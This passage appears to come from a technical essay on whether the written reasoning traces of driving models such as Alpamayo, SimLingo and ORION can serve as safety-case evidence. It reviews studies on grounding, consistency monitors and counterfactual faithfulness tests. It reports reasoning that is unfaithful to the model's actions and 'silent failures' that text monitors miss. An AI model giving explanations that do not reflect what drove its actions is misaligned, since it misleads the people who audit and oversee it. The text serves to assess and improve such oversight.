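A developer may cite a model's reasoning traces as proof of safe behaviour, using a sentence such as "yielding to the pedestrian" in place of a measurement of whether the car yielded. This support is circular, because the model's report of its own driving is convincing only to a reader who already trusts the model. The claim needs a record of the car's speed and position, and a separate record of who was on the crossing. An assessor can use these records to decide whether the car yielded without reading the traces.

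Citing traces as proof of scene understanding is circular in the same way as Roxanne's reasoning until someone compares the traces with the scene. Rushby suggests running the system in a simulated world whose contents the engineers know and comparing the system's picture of that world with the original. The engineers can then obscure lane markings, for example, until the two diverge, to learn how robust the system is. Rushby's comparison uses the system's internal model of the world, whereas a written trace may omit objects that the network has detected. A match between trace and scene is therefore good evidence that the text is accurate, but weaker evidence about everything else the network does with the images.

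Proving why the car did what it did is harder, because even a perfect record of the scene is not enough. An assessor who accepts the model's text as proof assumes that the model's account of its own workings is accurate, which is the point in question. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was like asking a man whether he is honest. Only an experiment that alters the images or the text can supply the support.

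Using traces as a source of hazards to test is not circular, because the test supplies the evidence. If a trace describes a cyclist as a road sign, engineers can send a dummy cyclist across the test track and see what the car does. If the trace was misleading, they lose an afternoon. Developers need such leads because many accidents fall outside the common scenarios. Rushby mentions one set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half took 5,287. But a developer who treats a list of hazards drawn from traces as complete is doing what Greenwell and colleagues call "arguing from ignorance", citing a lack of contrary evidence without a sufficiently exhaustive search for it. Developers also have to find hazards through accident records and people who know the roads.

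Investigators can also use a trace as a lead after an accident. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, notes that some projects need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons. If the model wrote "the road is clear" seconds before the car hit a pedestrian, investigators would have reason to suspect perception rather than the brakes. They could then check the brake records and run the stored images through the model again, with and without the pedestrian. The support becomes circular if their final report cites the model's sentence as proof of the cause. They could easily make this mistake with an explanation the model wrote after the crash, because it will probably be longer and more helpful than anything in the log.

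The remaining use is as an input to a runtime check, a program that monitors the system while it drives and intervenes when something looks wrong. This is not circular if the developer claims only what the check can do. To catch a missed pedestrian, the check needs information about the scene from a source other than the text and the path. Rushby proposes monitors that use the same sensors as the model but different algorithms and training data. These might catch an error that the model learned in training, but a camera facing the sun could mislead both the model and the monitors, so adding a radar or laser scanner would help more. The developer also has to measure how often the check misses a deliberately planted error and show that the car can respond in time. The argument becomes circular again if the safety case counts every hour without an alarm as an hour in which the model was right.

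Work on interpretability in safety cases gives explanations a similarly limited role. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) includes a safety argument that shows where and how explanation methods can contribute, and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient alone to assure safety. Ward describes interpretability as one way to provide assurance, with a purpose that varies by project. Where no accident is permissible, for example, people may need to predict what the model will do more than they need to explain what it did.

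Ward and Ibrahim Habli have also published an argument pattern for interpretability, a reusable template for this part of a safety case. A developer who adapts such a template to a driving model should state in the goal what the explanation is for and who will use it. For example, the developer could claim that investigators find the cause of a failure sooner when they have the traces, and test this by giving the traces to some investigators and not to others. The test could show that the claim is false, and its result does not depend on trusting the model.

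### When a trace reveals a fault

If a model writes that a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing and the car keeps its speed, that trace should usually change the assessor's mind more than one in which the model writes that the road is clear and the car keeps its speed. A model that works and a model that misses pedestrians in low sun both often write that the road is clear, so the clean trace has a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning it is about as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A model that works should very rarely write that a pedestrian is on the crossing and still plan to drive on.

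The difference is greater because the developer claims that the vehicle yields throughout its operating conditions. One confirmed failure counts against the whole claim, while one success supports it for only a single crossing. An engineer can also confirm the failure from the video and the speed record, and then nobody has to rely on the trace.

Some errors are more likely than others to show up in a model's written reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if eyesight were unreliable at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would stop trusting it, but if it were wrong in a systematic way, they might never notice. A driving model with random errors might put a pedestrian on the crossing in one trace and leave her out of the next, a tenth of a second later, but a model with a systematic blind spot writes consistent and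 sensible text. A log with no apparent errors is therefore some evidence against random errors but hardly any against a blind spot.

A trace that seems to reveal a fault can also mislead. The pedestrian it mentions may not have existed, in which case keeping the car's speed was correct and only the text was wrong. A developer may also have trained the model to write cautious remarks. If the model writes "visibility is poor" as often in bright sunshine as in fog, the remark is not evidence of poor visibility.

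Questioning a model after the event produces even weaker evidence of faults. An engineer who asks it to name three mistakes from its last drive will probably get three, whether or not it made any. This kind of investigation can't count against the claim that the model is faulty, so it should be treated the same way as one that can't count against the claim that the model is safe.

Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine fault. Suppose the model wrote "unsure whether this is a person" in 40 difficult cases, and the developer infers that it would have written something similar in any other difficult case, so the rest of the log must be easy driving. The 40 cases show only that the model sometimes reports uncertainty. To learn how often it fails to report it, someone has to collect difficult cases without relying on the model's text.

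### NVIDIA's claim about certification

NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026) is a product page for manufacturers who need interpretable outputs to meet safety certification requirements. NVIDIA recommends its Alpamayo models because, it says, their reasoning traces allow engineers to "audit exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision". NVIDIA also says this transparency lets developers inspect and validate the decision-making process to meet regional safety standards.

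The page mixes three claims. The first is that engineers can read a reason beside each planned path, which the log alone is enough to show. The second is that this reason is exactly why the model chose the path, which is a claim about faithfulness. The third is that the resulting vehicle is safe enough to certify, which is a claim about behaviour. The evidence for faithfulness comes from the model itself, and a model that wrote plausible but false reasons would give the engineers just as much to read. NVIDIA's extra training to make the text and path agree may even make a false reason harder to spot.

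NVIDIA's page is marketing and makes no safety argument, so it isn't circular. A manufacturer's safety case would be circular if it copied the page's sentence about auditing and supported it only with a log of the model's reasoning traces. Along with the model, NVIDIA offers AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, and over 1,700 hours of recorded driving. A simulator can record exactly where each simulated pedestrian was, and people can label the pedestrians in recorded drives. An assessor could check the traces against either record.

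NVIDIA describes the combination as a "self-reinforcing development loop". That is a reasonable way to improve a model, but an assessor needs test drives kept outside the loop, because the model may already have learned from those inside it. The dataset is also small for any direct claim about deaths. At 20 miles an hour, the speed Rushby assumes in such calculations, 1,700 hours comes to 34,000 miles. Rushby puts the fatal accident rate for human drivers in the United States at a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, the dataset would have to be nearly 3,000 times longer to contain one fatal accident on average.

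### The SimLingo safety case

A published safety case gives an assessor more to examine than a product page. *SimLingo* (2025) presents a model that drives using only camera images, handles language tasks and follows instructions, with results from the CARLA driving simulator. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for it in GSN. They focus mainly on users who give dangerous instructions, such as telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it.

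Yu and colleagues began with a hazard analysis that lists five functions of the system and nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. They then used two templates to break down the goals that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its stated context is the simulator, so the argument does not extend to real streets. They list patterns for explainability as future work.

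The method for building the case begins by analyzing the system's documentation and outputs. Near the end, the algorithm takes each goal that has no smaller goals beneath it, finds a suitable solution in the system's documents, and attaches it. The algorithm has no separate step for checking what produced the solution. A system document could be a table of collisions that the simulator counted or a sample of text that SimLingo wrote, so the missing step isn't enough to call the whole case circular. The assessor has to read each solution in the paper's figures and the project's repository and trace it to its source before judging any of them circular.

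The hazard analysis can help identify which claims need the closest scrutiny. One of SimLingo's listed functions is to provide commentary on the current driving scenario. Samples of the commentary are direct evidence that SimLingo produces it, and the simulator's record can show whether it fits the scenario. Another listed function is to process camera information properly, which is also a goal in the safety case. If the commentary were the only solution under that goal, the support would be epistemically circular. A solution that only cited the list of functions would restate the conclusion as a premise, because the list sets out what the system should be able to do.

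For the goal about dangerous instructions, the assessor should check whether "reject" refers to a written refusal or to what the car does. According to the *SimLingo* project page, answering questions about images is useful for driving only if the answers are consistent with the model's actions. The evidence should therefore include the car's recorded movements after each instruction.

Someone also has to decide which instructions were dangerous. Yu and colleagues conclude that the answer depends heavily on context, and that instructions need explicit labels as safe or dangerous. If analysts assign the labels before the test, the results can show that SimLingo obeyed an instruction it should have rejected. The results couldn't show this if the labels came from SimLingo's own replies, because every instruction it accepted would count as safe and it would get a perfect score.

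## Checking the reasoning against the scene and the action

An assessor who wants to use a reasoning trace as evidence has to check its grounding against a separate record of the scene, and its consistency against the planned path. The consistency check is much easier, because a developer can run it on every log entry without knowing who was on the road, but its result means little until someone has checked the grounding.

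### Which pedestrians the text should mention

The scene record can come from a simulator or from labels on recorded drives, which people either add themselves or check after a program has added them. Comparing the text with this record can show whether the text mentions a pedestrian who wasn't there or leaves out one who was.

Omissions in a reasoning trace are harder to judge than inventions. NVIDIA's training traces for *Alpamayo-R1* include only the factors that motivate the driving decision, so a trace that ignores a man walking away along the pavement may be what the designers intended. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) reports this selectiveness in the CARLA simulator. Alpamayo-R1 mentioned a car stopped in the next lane 98.6 per cent of the time from more than 20 metres away, but only 56.9 per cent of the time between 10 and 20 metres, when the car had moved to the edge of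 the view and no longer affected the drive. If the stopped car blocked the lane, the model mentioned it every time. But relevance does not explain every omission. Alpamayo 1.5 failed to mention a pedestrian in its own lane about a quarter of the time at 10 to 20 metres, although such omissions may have been more frequent because CARLA's images differ from the real footage NVIDIA trained the model on.

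Before anyone starts labelling, the developer therefore needs a written rule for which pedestrians count. *WorkDrive* (2026), which concerns driving through roadworks, draws a corridor around the car's future path and counts an object as on the path if the bottom centre of its outline falls inside. This rule suits traffic cones, but it leaves out a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step off. If the corridor followed the driving model's own planned path, the model's output would also partly determine which pedestrians count.

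*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects more finely. An object is active if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second through its own movement, like a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. Anything else is a distractor. The benchmark applies these definitions to recorded drives. An assessor who applied them to the driving model's own behaviour would misclassify the missed pedestrian, because the car was not responding to her and removing her would have changed nothing. The assessor has to consider instead whether removing her would have changed what a competent driver did.

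Automatic labelling of this kind needs supervision. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft a graph of each scene, and human reviewers had to edit 46 per cent of the 3,189 valid drafts. Nine in ten edits changed an object's status, most often from a cause to a distractor.

They then wrote 7,285 questions from the corrected graphs and put them to 13 models. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, below the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they pair it with as its backbone, scored 70.6 per cent. Replies that the scoring program couldn't parse counted as wrong, so formatting may explain some of Alpamayo's shortfall. Answering questions about which objects matter is also a different task from writing a true sentence while driving. The result is a reason to check Alpamayo's grounding closely, but it doesn't measure how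 often its traces are false.

### Labelling the scene without seeing the path

Whoever labels a trace as true or false should see the scene and the text but not the planned path, because someone who knows that the car braked may be more likely to see a pedestrian in a blurred shape. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) applies a similar rule to an automatic judge, which receives the camera frames, the car's motion and the text but not the correct manoeuvre. The judge must state a short fact about the frames before each verdict. It is instructed to check whether every object cited is clearly visible, whether any claim is invented or contradicts the frames, and whether the text names at least one concrete cue.

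These three tests are good for catching invented details, but a trace that correctly named a parked van and left out the pedestrian beside it would pass them all. The instructions also tell the judge to treat anything not clearly visible as absent, so the judge would treat a woman hidden by sun glare as absent, just as the driving model would. To check the pedestrian claim, the labeller needs a record from another sensor, or at least another viewpoint.

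People also disagree about grounding more than one might expect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, four annotators labelled 100 traces. Average agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.475 on whether the scene description fitted the images and 0.600 on whether the path carried out the stated action. The researchers also trained an automatic critic on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model whose judgments they had first compared with the annotators'. The critic was also weaker on grounding, with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 against 0.88 for the stated action. They then used the critic as a reward in training a driving model. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but a developer who does it can't cite that critic's approval as an independent check.

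Nguyen and colleagues found labelling much easier. A majority vote of three language models agreed almost perfectly with a human (kappa = 0.97) on whether a trace mentioned the object in question. The simulator supplied the object's true type and position, so the labellers only had to read the text. Much of the difficulty of grounding evidently lies in establishing what was in the scene, so a good scene record improves the labels more than a better reader of the traces does.

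### Turning a path into an action

A planned path is a list of positions and speeds, so the consistency check needs rules for when a path counts as "stopped" or "slowed". *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) uses fixed thresholds. If the text states a stop, the planned speed must end below 0.5 metres per second. If it states a turn, the path must move the car more than one metre sideways in the stated direction. Slowing down has a similar threshold.

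The stopping rule can fail a car that is behaving correctly. Suppose the model sees the woman 50 metres ahead, writes that it will stop, and brakes gently from 40 km/h at 1.5 metres per second squared. The car will stop after about 41 metres, well short of the crossing, but this will take 7.4 seconds. The plan covers only 6.4 seconds, and at its end the car is still moving at 1.5 metres per second, so the rule records that the model said it would stop and did not. A better rule would check whether the car would stop before the crossing if it kept braking at the same rate.

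Nguyen and colleagues make their thresholds depend on speed. They treat "maintain speed" as an instruction to accelerate if the car is moving at less than 5 metres per second, since a car that has nearly stopped has no cruising speed to maintain. Below 1 metre per second, a car that holds its speed can still count as obeying an instruction to slow down. They assign each text and each path a set of plausible actions, and the two agree if the sets overlap. They also average over metres of road instead of seconds. Otherwise a ten-second wait at a red light, with 100 readings, would count five times as much as two seconds of cruising, with 20.

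Even with these allowances, agreement for Alpamayo-R1 fell to 40 per cent within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the car slowing early, so that it was already crawling while its stated intention was still to slow down. Without the speeds, the same figure would suggest that the car ignores its stated intention where it matters most. An assessor should therefore look at the speeds behind any low consistency score before treating it as a hazard.

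### The fidelity study of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, 300 runs in all, and 282 of these had the obstacle labels needed to check the text. Their measure of grounding is entity fidelity:

entity fidelity = objects both mentioned and present ÷ objects mentioned or relevant

If a car ahead and a pedestrian are relevant, and the text mentions the car and a nonexistent cyclist, one of the three objects matches, so the score is one third. Action fidelity is 1 if the path meets the threshold for the stated action and 0 otherwise.

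Entity fidelity averaged 35.3 per cent and action fidelity 49.6 per cent. The headline overall fidelity of 42.5 per cent is the mean of the two. The model failed to carry out 37.9 per cent of its stated stops and 31 per cent of its stated decelerations. The abstract of the revised *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) repeats the 42.5 and 37.9 per cent figures.

The overall figure does not support the abstract's claim that the reasoning matches the scene less than half the time. Under the formula, an accurate trace that mentions only the car ahead scores one third if a pedestrian and a crossing vehicle are also in range. The study counted only 25 invented objects, so omissions must account for most of the low entity score, and Alpamayo-R1's training encourages them.

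The same problem affects the 94 missed pedestrians. A pedestrian counted as relevant if she was within 30 metres of the car lengthways and 15 metres to either side. This box extends behind the car, so it includes someone on the pavement whom the car has already passed, but excludes someone on a crossing 50 metres ahead. The paper reports 94 scenes, but there were only 100 clips and its percentage corresponds to 94 of the 282 runs, so the same pedestrian could be counted up to three times. Some of the 94 may well have been people the model should have seen but missed, but the published count doesn't show how many.

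Mayumu and colleagues identified objects and actions in the text by matching keywords. This method can find "pedestrian" in a sentence stating that no pedestrian is present, and miss a pedestrian whom the text calls "a child". The obstacle labels cover cars, people, trailers and trams, so they can't confirm a trace that cites a red light.

The figure for stops is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of stated stops, and 11 failures out of 29 would give the same percentage as 22 out of 58. Some of the failures could also be gentle braking that the plan was too short to complete. The paper reports a mean consistency of 48.3 per cent, although every action with a reported rate scored at least 62 per cent, and keeping lane and nudging scored 100. The mean could be that low only if other actions, or traces with no recognisable action, scored much lower.

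Two of the study's findings depend less on these choices. When Mayumu and colleagues changed only the random seed, the model gave differing explanations of the same scene in 88 of the 100 clips. Some of the differences may be only in wording, but a developer who tests each scene once sees only one of several possible explanations. Low-fidelity runs also produced paths that were 34.5 per cent less accurate on average. A separate experiment with blurred images tests influence rather than truth. An assessor can reasonably use the study to reject an assumption that Alpamayo-R1's text is accurate and that its path follows the text, but should not copy the study's percentages into a safety case as error rates.

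### The 150 pairs from Alpamayo 1.5

*Drive the Thoughts* uses human judgment instead of keywords. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, on scenes reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 traces, each paired with a path. They called a trace reliable if everything it cited to justify the manoeuvre was true and visible, the manoeuvre was safe in the actual scene, and the reasons made sense of the manoeuvre. One trace called for keeping distance from a lead vehicle, but that vehicle was in the next lane, so the trace failed the first condition. Another failed the second because it called for nudging left to overtake, into the path of an oncoming car.

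The annotators watched the video up to the moment of planning, without seeing the path, and found 100 of the 150 traces reliable. Of the other 50, 43 had a grounding failure, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent, with some failing in two ways. Traces about routine driving were the most reliable. Of those about keeping lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. Eight traces are too few to estimate a rate, but the pedestrian claim is about yielding, and a developer who quoted only the overall two thirds would hide that result.

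The researchers then compared each reliable trace with its path. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the path contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or differed from it materially, for instance by only slowing when the stated manoeuvre was a full stop. They separately judged whether following each path would create a hazard.

| Trace | Path compared with trace | Pairs | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|---|
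| Reliable | Consistent | 74 | 2 |
| Reliable | Inconsistent | 26 | 7 |
| Unreliable | Not used in the monitor tests | 50 | 8 |

Unsafe paths made up 27 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and 3 per cent of the consistent ones. A mismatch is therefore a real warning when the text is true and sensible, although 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe. Two paths were unsafe even though they matched a reliable trace. This can happen because a short sentence may not specify how much a car should slow for a pedestrian, so the car can match the text without slowing enough.

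These percentages are based on nine unsafe paths. The researchers also chose scenes for variety, not to match ordinary traffic, so the rates don't apply to a fleet. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second labelled ten independently and agreed on nine of the reliability labels and all ten of the other labels. To get more unsafe cases, the team searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and settled on 15 unsafe paths with reliable traces, of which 10 were inconsistent. Agreement was lower on these scenes, where the second annotator accepted only 13 of the 19 reliability labels first proposed. Accuracy on hard scenes matters most in a safety case, so the developer should have at least two people label all of them.

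### Lane position and false alarms

The researchers also built automatic monitors to find the 26 inconsistent pairs. The simplest monitor matched phrases in the text to actions computed from the path, and did poorly. The other two gave the text and the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which scored their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm.

One judge-based monitor supplied positions measured from a straight line along the car's initial heading. On a bend, a car that stays in its lane moves far from that line. In one pair, the text read "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved left, as stated, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

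The lane-aware monitor adds this second measurement. It takes candidate routes from a detailed map and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the path:

route = the candidate j that minimises Σₖ eₖⱼ²

where eₖⱼ is the sideways distance of point k on the path from the centre of route j. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the number of consistent pairs wrongly flagged fell from 15 to 4, and the number of inconsistent pairs caught rose from 18 to 21. The F₁ score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of inconsistencies caught, rose from 0.61 to 0.82. It rose for the other three judges too. The researchers changed the scoring instructions and examples to suit the new measurements, so the map may not deserve all the credit. And because the monitor chooses the route that fits the path best, a car taking a wrong turning could still appear well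 centred in a lane.

The reference line also matters in other studies. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 followed its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, and that the endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths differed sideways by a median of one centimetre. Before citing this as a failure to follow the stated direction, an assessor should find out whether the endpoints were corrected for the curve of the road.

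The best monitor raised 25 alarms on the 100 reliable pairs. Seven were for unsafe paths and 18 for safe ones, so most were false alarms about safety. In 14 of those 18, the path did depart from the text, but harmlessly. The monitor misread the other four. A more accurate monitor would remove those four alarms but still raise the other 14, because inconsistency between the text and the path is only weakly linked to danger.

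How much this matters depends on what the car does after an alarm. Logging the plan for later review does little harm, but braking hard for no reason 18 times out of 25 could cause rear-end collisions. A developer can set the system to raise an alarm only at the lowest score. With the same judge, this made 88 per cent of alarms correct about inconsistency but caught only 27 per cent of the inconsistent pairs. Waiting for two flagged plans in a row had a milder effect in a test with a smaller judge, lowering the share it caught from 88 per cent to 60.

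Speed is another obstacle, because the model replans ten times a second. With the second most accurate judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the lane-aware monitor took a median of 3.75 seconds per verdict. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 42 of the 50 metres to the crossing in that time. The only judge that nearly kept up, at about a tenth of a second, was the least accurate with lane information (F₁ of 0.65). The researchers didn't measure the delay for Opus 5.5. A safety case that quotes 0.82 for a monitor running in the car should therefore include that monitor's time per verdict.

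### Why the grounding check comes first

Even a perfect consistency monitor would pass the trace and path from the missed-pedestrian example. It would also raise an alarm if the text were just as false but the path correctly slowed for the woman anyway. So when the text is false, checking whether it agrees with the path doesn't establish whether the path is safe.

Such cases were common among the 150 pairs, where one trace in three failed the reliability test. Those traces accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe paths. The figures of 27 and 3 per cent, and the monitor's 0.82, apply only to the 100 pairs left after people watched the video and removed those with unreliable traces. The researchers state that they assume the monitors receive reliable traces and that screening for reliability at run time is still to be done. A car on the road has no annotators, so a developer who cites these results has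 to say what will screen the traces instead and how often it will let a false one through.

For tests before release, the developer can do the sorting by hand. Labellers who haven't seen the paths check each trace against the scene record, using the rule about which pedestrians count. Only the traces that pass go on to the consistency check. The safety case should report how many traces failed for each manoeuvre. It should also examine their paths, because a trace that makes a false statement about a crossing may accompany a path that would have hit a pedestrian.

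## Testing whether the reasoning influences the action

A reasoning trace can be true and match the planned path without having influenced that path. Suppose a driving model's text and its path each respond correctly to a visible pedestrian 95 per cent of the time, and neither influences the other. If their errors are independent, the two agree in about 90 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), because both depend on the same images. If they make the same errors, as in the missed-pedestrian example, they agree every time.

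AutoVLA, which writes its path as tokens after its reasoning, shows that agreement between the two can be weak evidence that the reasoning influences the path. Manalu and colleagues found that in one dataset, the path went the stated way in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text gave a decision to go left or right. In the same dataset, replacing the stated decision with one from a different scene moved the path, on average, only about a centimetre further than a harmless rewording did. A rewrite that changed the decision had more effect, about 20 centimetres, but deleting the text moved the path by 45 centimetres.

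### Changing the scene or changing the text

An experimenter can test for influence by editing the pedestrian out of the images, running the model again and comparing the new text and path with the originals. If the car slows just as much without her, her presence wasn't necessary for the slowing, even if the text gave her as the reason. She might still have been sufficient, if a red light behind her would also have stopped the car. If the text no longer mentions her and the car keeps its speed, she affected both the text and the path. That still doesn't show that the text affected the path, because the images feed into both.

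The alternative is to change the text. The experimenter keeps the images and the car's recent motion the same, replaces "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a sentence about a clear road, and lets the model plan a path from the new text. Because only the text differs, any change in the path must come from it. The method originated in research on language models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) reports experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the final answer changed. This kind of test can't show that the pedestrian was there or that she made the car slow. A developer who claims that the car slowed for her, and that the written reasoning helped make it slow, needs both experiments.

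Both need controls. A model may react to any new wording, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the change that a paraphrase causes. They also keep the random seed fixed, because the model can take different paths from identical inputs.

In their scene test, Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the models had named as reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always match the new stated manoeuvre. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated action from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers found such cases by inspection and give no rate.

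The objects in the test came from the models' own text, so the test could never include a pedestrian whom the text left out. To test the pedestrian claim, the developer should instead choose people from the scene record and also add pedestrians to empty crossings.

### The blurred-image test of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues, who produced the fidelity scores for Alpamayo-R1, also blurred the model's front-camera images and covered a tenth of the area with a rectangle, to imitate bad weather and a degraded sensor. Both the text and the path changed in 221 of 265 valid runs (83.4 per cent), which they labelled faithful. Only the path changed in 38 runs (14.3 per cent), which they call silent failures because anyone monitoring the text would miss the change. Only the text changed in five runs, and neither changed in one.

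The text often changes without any blurring. Across three runs on clean images with different random seeds, it differed in 88 of 100 clips. If one run differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs differ, and if all three differ, every pair does. Two clean runs picked at random from the same clip would therefore have different text in between 59 and 88 per cent of cases. The text changed in 85 per cent of the blurred runs, so the blurring may have changed many explanations or hardly any. A second set of runs on clean images would have settled this, but the paper reports no such control and doesn't say whether each blurred run used the same seed as its clean counterpart.

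The silent failures are similarly hard to interpret because the path can also vary with the seed. The paper gives no threshold for how far a path had to move to count as changed. A silent failure could therefore be a run in which the text remained "keep lane" while the car drifted 20 centimetres within its lane, or one in which the car failed to brake.

Better controls would not justify the "faithful" label, because blurring the images could change both the reasoning and the action even if the reasoning had no influence on the action. Mayumu and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues as the model for their test, but Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. Only that kind of edit can separate the reasoning's influence on the action from the influence of the images.

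### A formula that irrelevant text satisfies

The paper also offers a formal definition of faithfulness. A perfectly faithful model, it states, satisfies

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the reasoning, T is the path (the trajectory) and X is the input. The quantity on the left is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the text would reduce someone's uncertainty about the path if they already knew the input.

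If a model's reasoning text has no effect on its path, someone who already knows the scene learns nothing about the path by reading the text, so the mutual information between text and path, given the scene, is zero. A measure that treats zero as perfect faithfulness would therefore give a perfect score to a model that attached random sentences to its paths.

A model that follows its text can also fail the definition. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the model writes "left" or "right" with equal probability and always steers as written. Given the scene, both paths are equally likely and the text determines which one the car takes, so the mutual information between the text and the path is one bit.

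Reversing the test would make more sense. If a model draws the random numbers for its text and its path independently, a value above zero means the path responds to something in the text, though not necessarily to its meaning. Mayumu and colleagues do not estimate this quantity. They cite the lower accuracy of paths in low-fidelity runs, which is a relation between different variables.

### Fog, noise and a common cause

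*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a larger study, removed the problem of random seeds by resetting the seed before every run, so a repeat on clean images would have produced the same text. The two researchers, who work at NVIDIA, ran the company's Alpamayo-R1 model on 1,996 recorded scenes with clean images and then under eight kinds of corruption: four levels of noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of fog. The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, about a third. The study's headline result is that the path moved 5.3 times as far on average when the text changed (21.8 metres) as when it stayed the same word for word (4.1 metres).

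The distances average about 10 metres over all the comparisons, but the clean and corrupted paths were each only about 2 metres, on average, from the recorded drive, so they can't typically have been 10 metres apart. The study's formula combines the gaps at every point of the path into a single figure. If it covers all 64 points, dividing by the square root of 64 gives typical gaps of 2.7 metres and 0.5 metres, and leaves the ratio of 5.3 unchanged. The study treats a deviation of 5 metres as unsafe and describes it as enough to cross several lanes, but on this reading it is a typical gap of about 0.6 metres.

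A common cause could produce that entire ratio. If fog hides the vehicle in front, the text changes from keeping distance to keeping lane and the path no longer leaves room, both because the model no longer detects the vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational and suggest that both outputs may draw on the same internal representation of the scene. The severity of the corruption explains only part of the link, which held within each condition, with ratios from 13.5 in light fog down to 2.7 under the heaviest noise. But scenes within a single condition also differ in how close the model is to losing an object, and that would change both the text and the path.

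Another of their results is harder to explain by a common cause alone. When they limited the model's text to a single token, which in effect suppressed the reasoning, the average path error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. It also rose under all eight corruptions. If the text were only a by-product, suppressing it should have made no difference, so the path evidently depends on something the model produces when it writes a trace. That could be the meaning of the words. But NVIDIA trained the path-planning network with a trace present, so the error may have risen because removing the trace gave the network unfamiliar input. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to keep a trace in place and change its content.

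A developer could still use a change in the text as an alarm, because an alarm only has to coincide with a deviation, whether or not the text influences the path. In this study, 83 per cent of the alarms coincided with a deviation above the threshold, and the alarms caught 65 per cent of such deviations. Under the heaviest noise, the text more often stayed fluent and unchanged while the path moved. The method also needs a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing successive frames instead, but have not yet tested this.

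### Replacing the text in ORION and Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues changed the models' reasoning text in the CARLA simulator, using empty roads so that no visible obstacle competed with the inserted text. For the Alpamayo models, they replaced the trace and recomputed the stored results that the action expert reads, so that it received exactly what it would have if the model had written the new sentence. As a control, they inserted the model's own text by the same procedure. This did not change the path in Alpamayo and changed it by less than 2 millimetres in ORION.

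ORION's text and path had agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, and generally agreed more closely than Alpamayo's. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, the path ORION planned for the next three seconds became 19 centimetres longer. In simulation, following these paths raised the car's mean speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

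One piece of text did slow ORION down. The model had generated this text, a recommendation to maintain speed, at a moment when the car braked. Inserting it elsewhere on the route shortened the path by 43 centimetres. The same words in random order shortened it by 42 centimetres, and the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 82. ORION's path therefore depends on the text, but not on what a reader would take the text to mean. Measuring only whether the path changed would not have revealed this.

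Alpamayo 1.5 responded in the expected direction. A sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened its path two seconds ahead by 39 centimetres, one about stopping for a pedestrian shortened it by 35, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 8. The effects of the stop sentences added up as the car moved. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position with the stationary-car sentence and 15 metres behind with the pedestrian sentence. The accelerate sentence had no clear effect over the same period. In Alpamayo-R1, the two stop sentences shortened the path by only 7 and 4 centimetres.

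Nguyen and colleagues regard the Alpamayo figures as upper bounds, because the models may depend more on text when simulated images are unfamiliar. Manalu and colleagues' experiments help address this concern because they tested the Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events. The table shows how much more movement each edit caused than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

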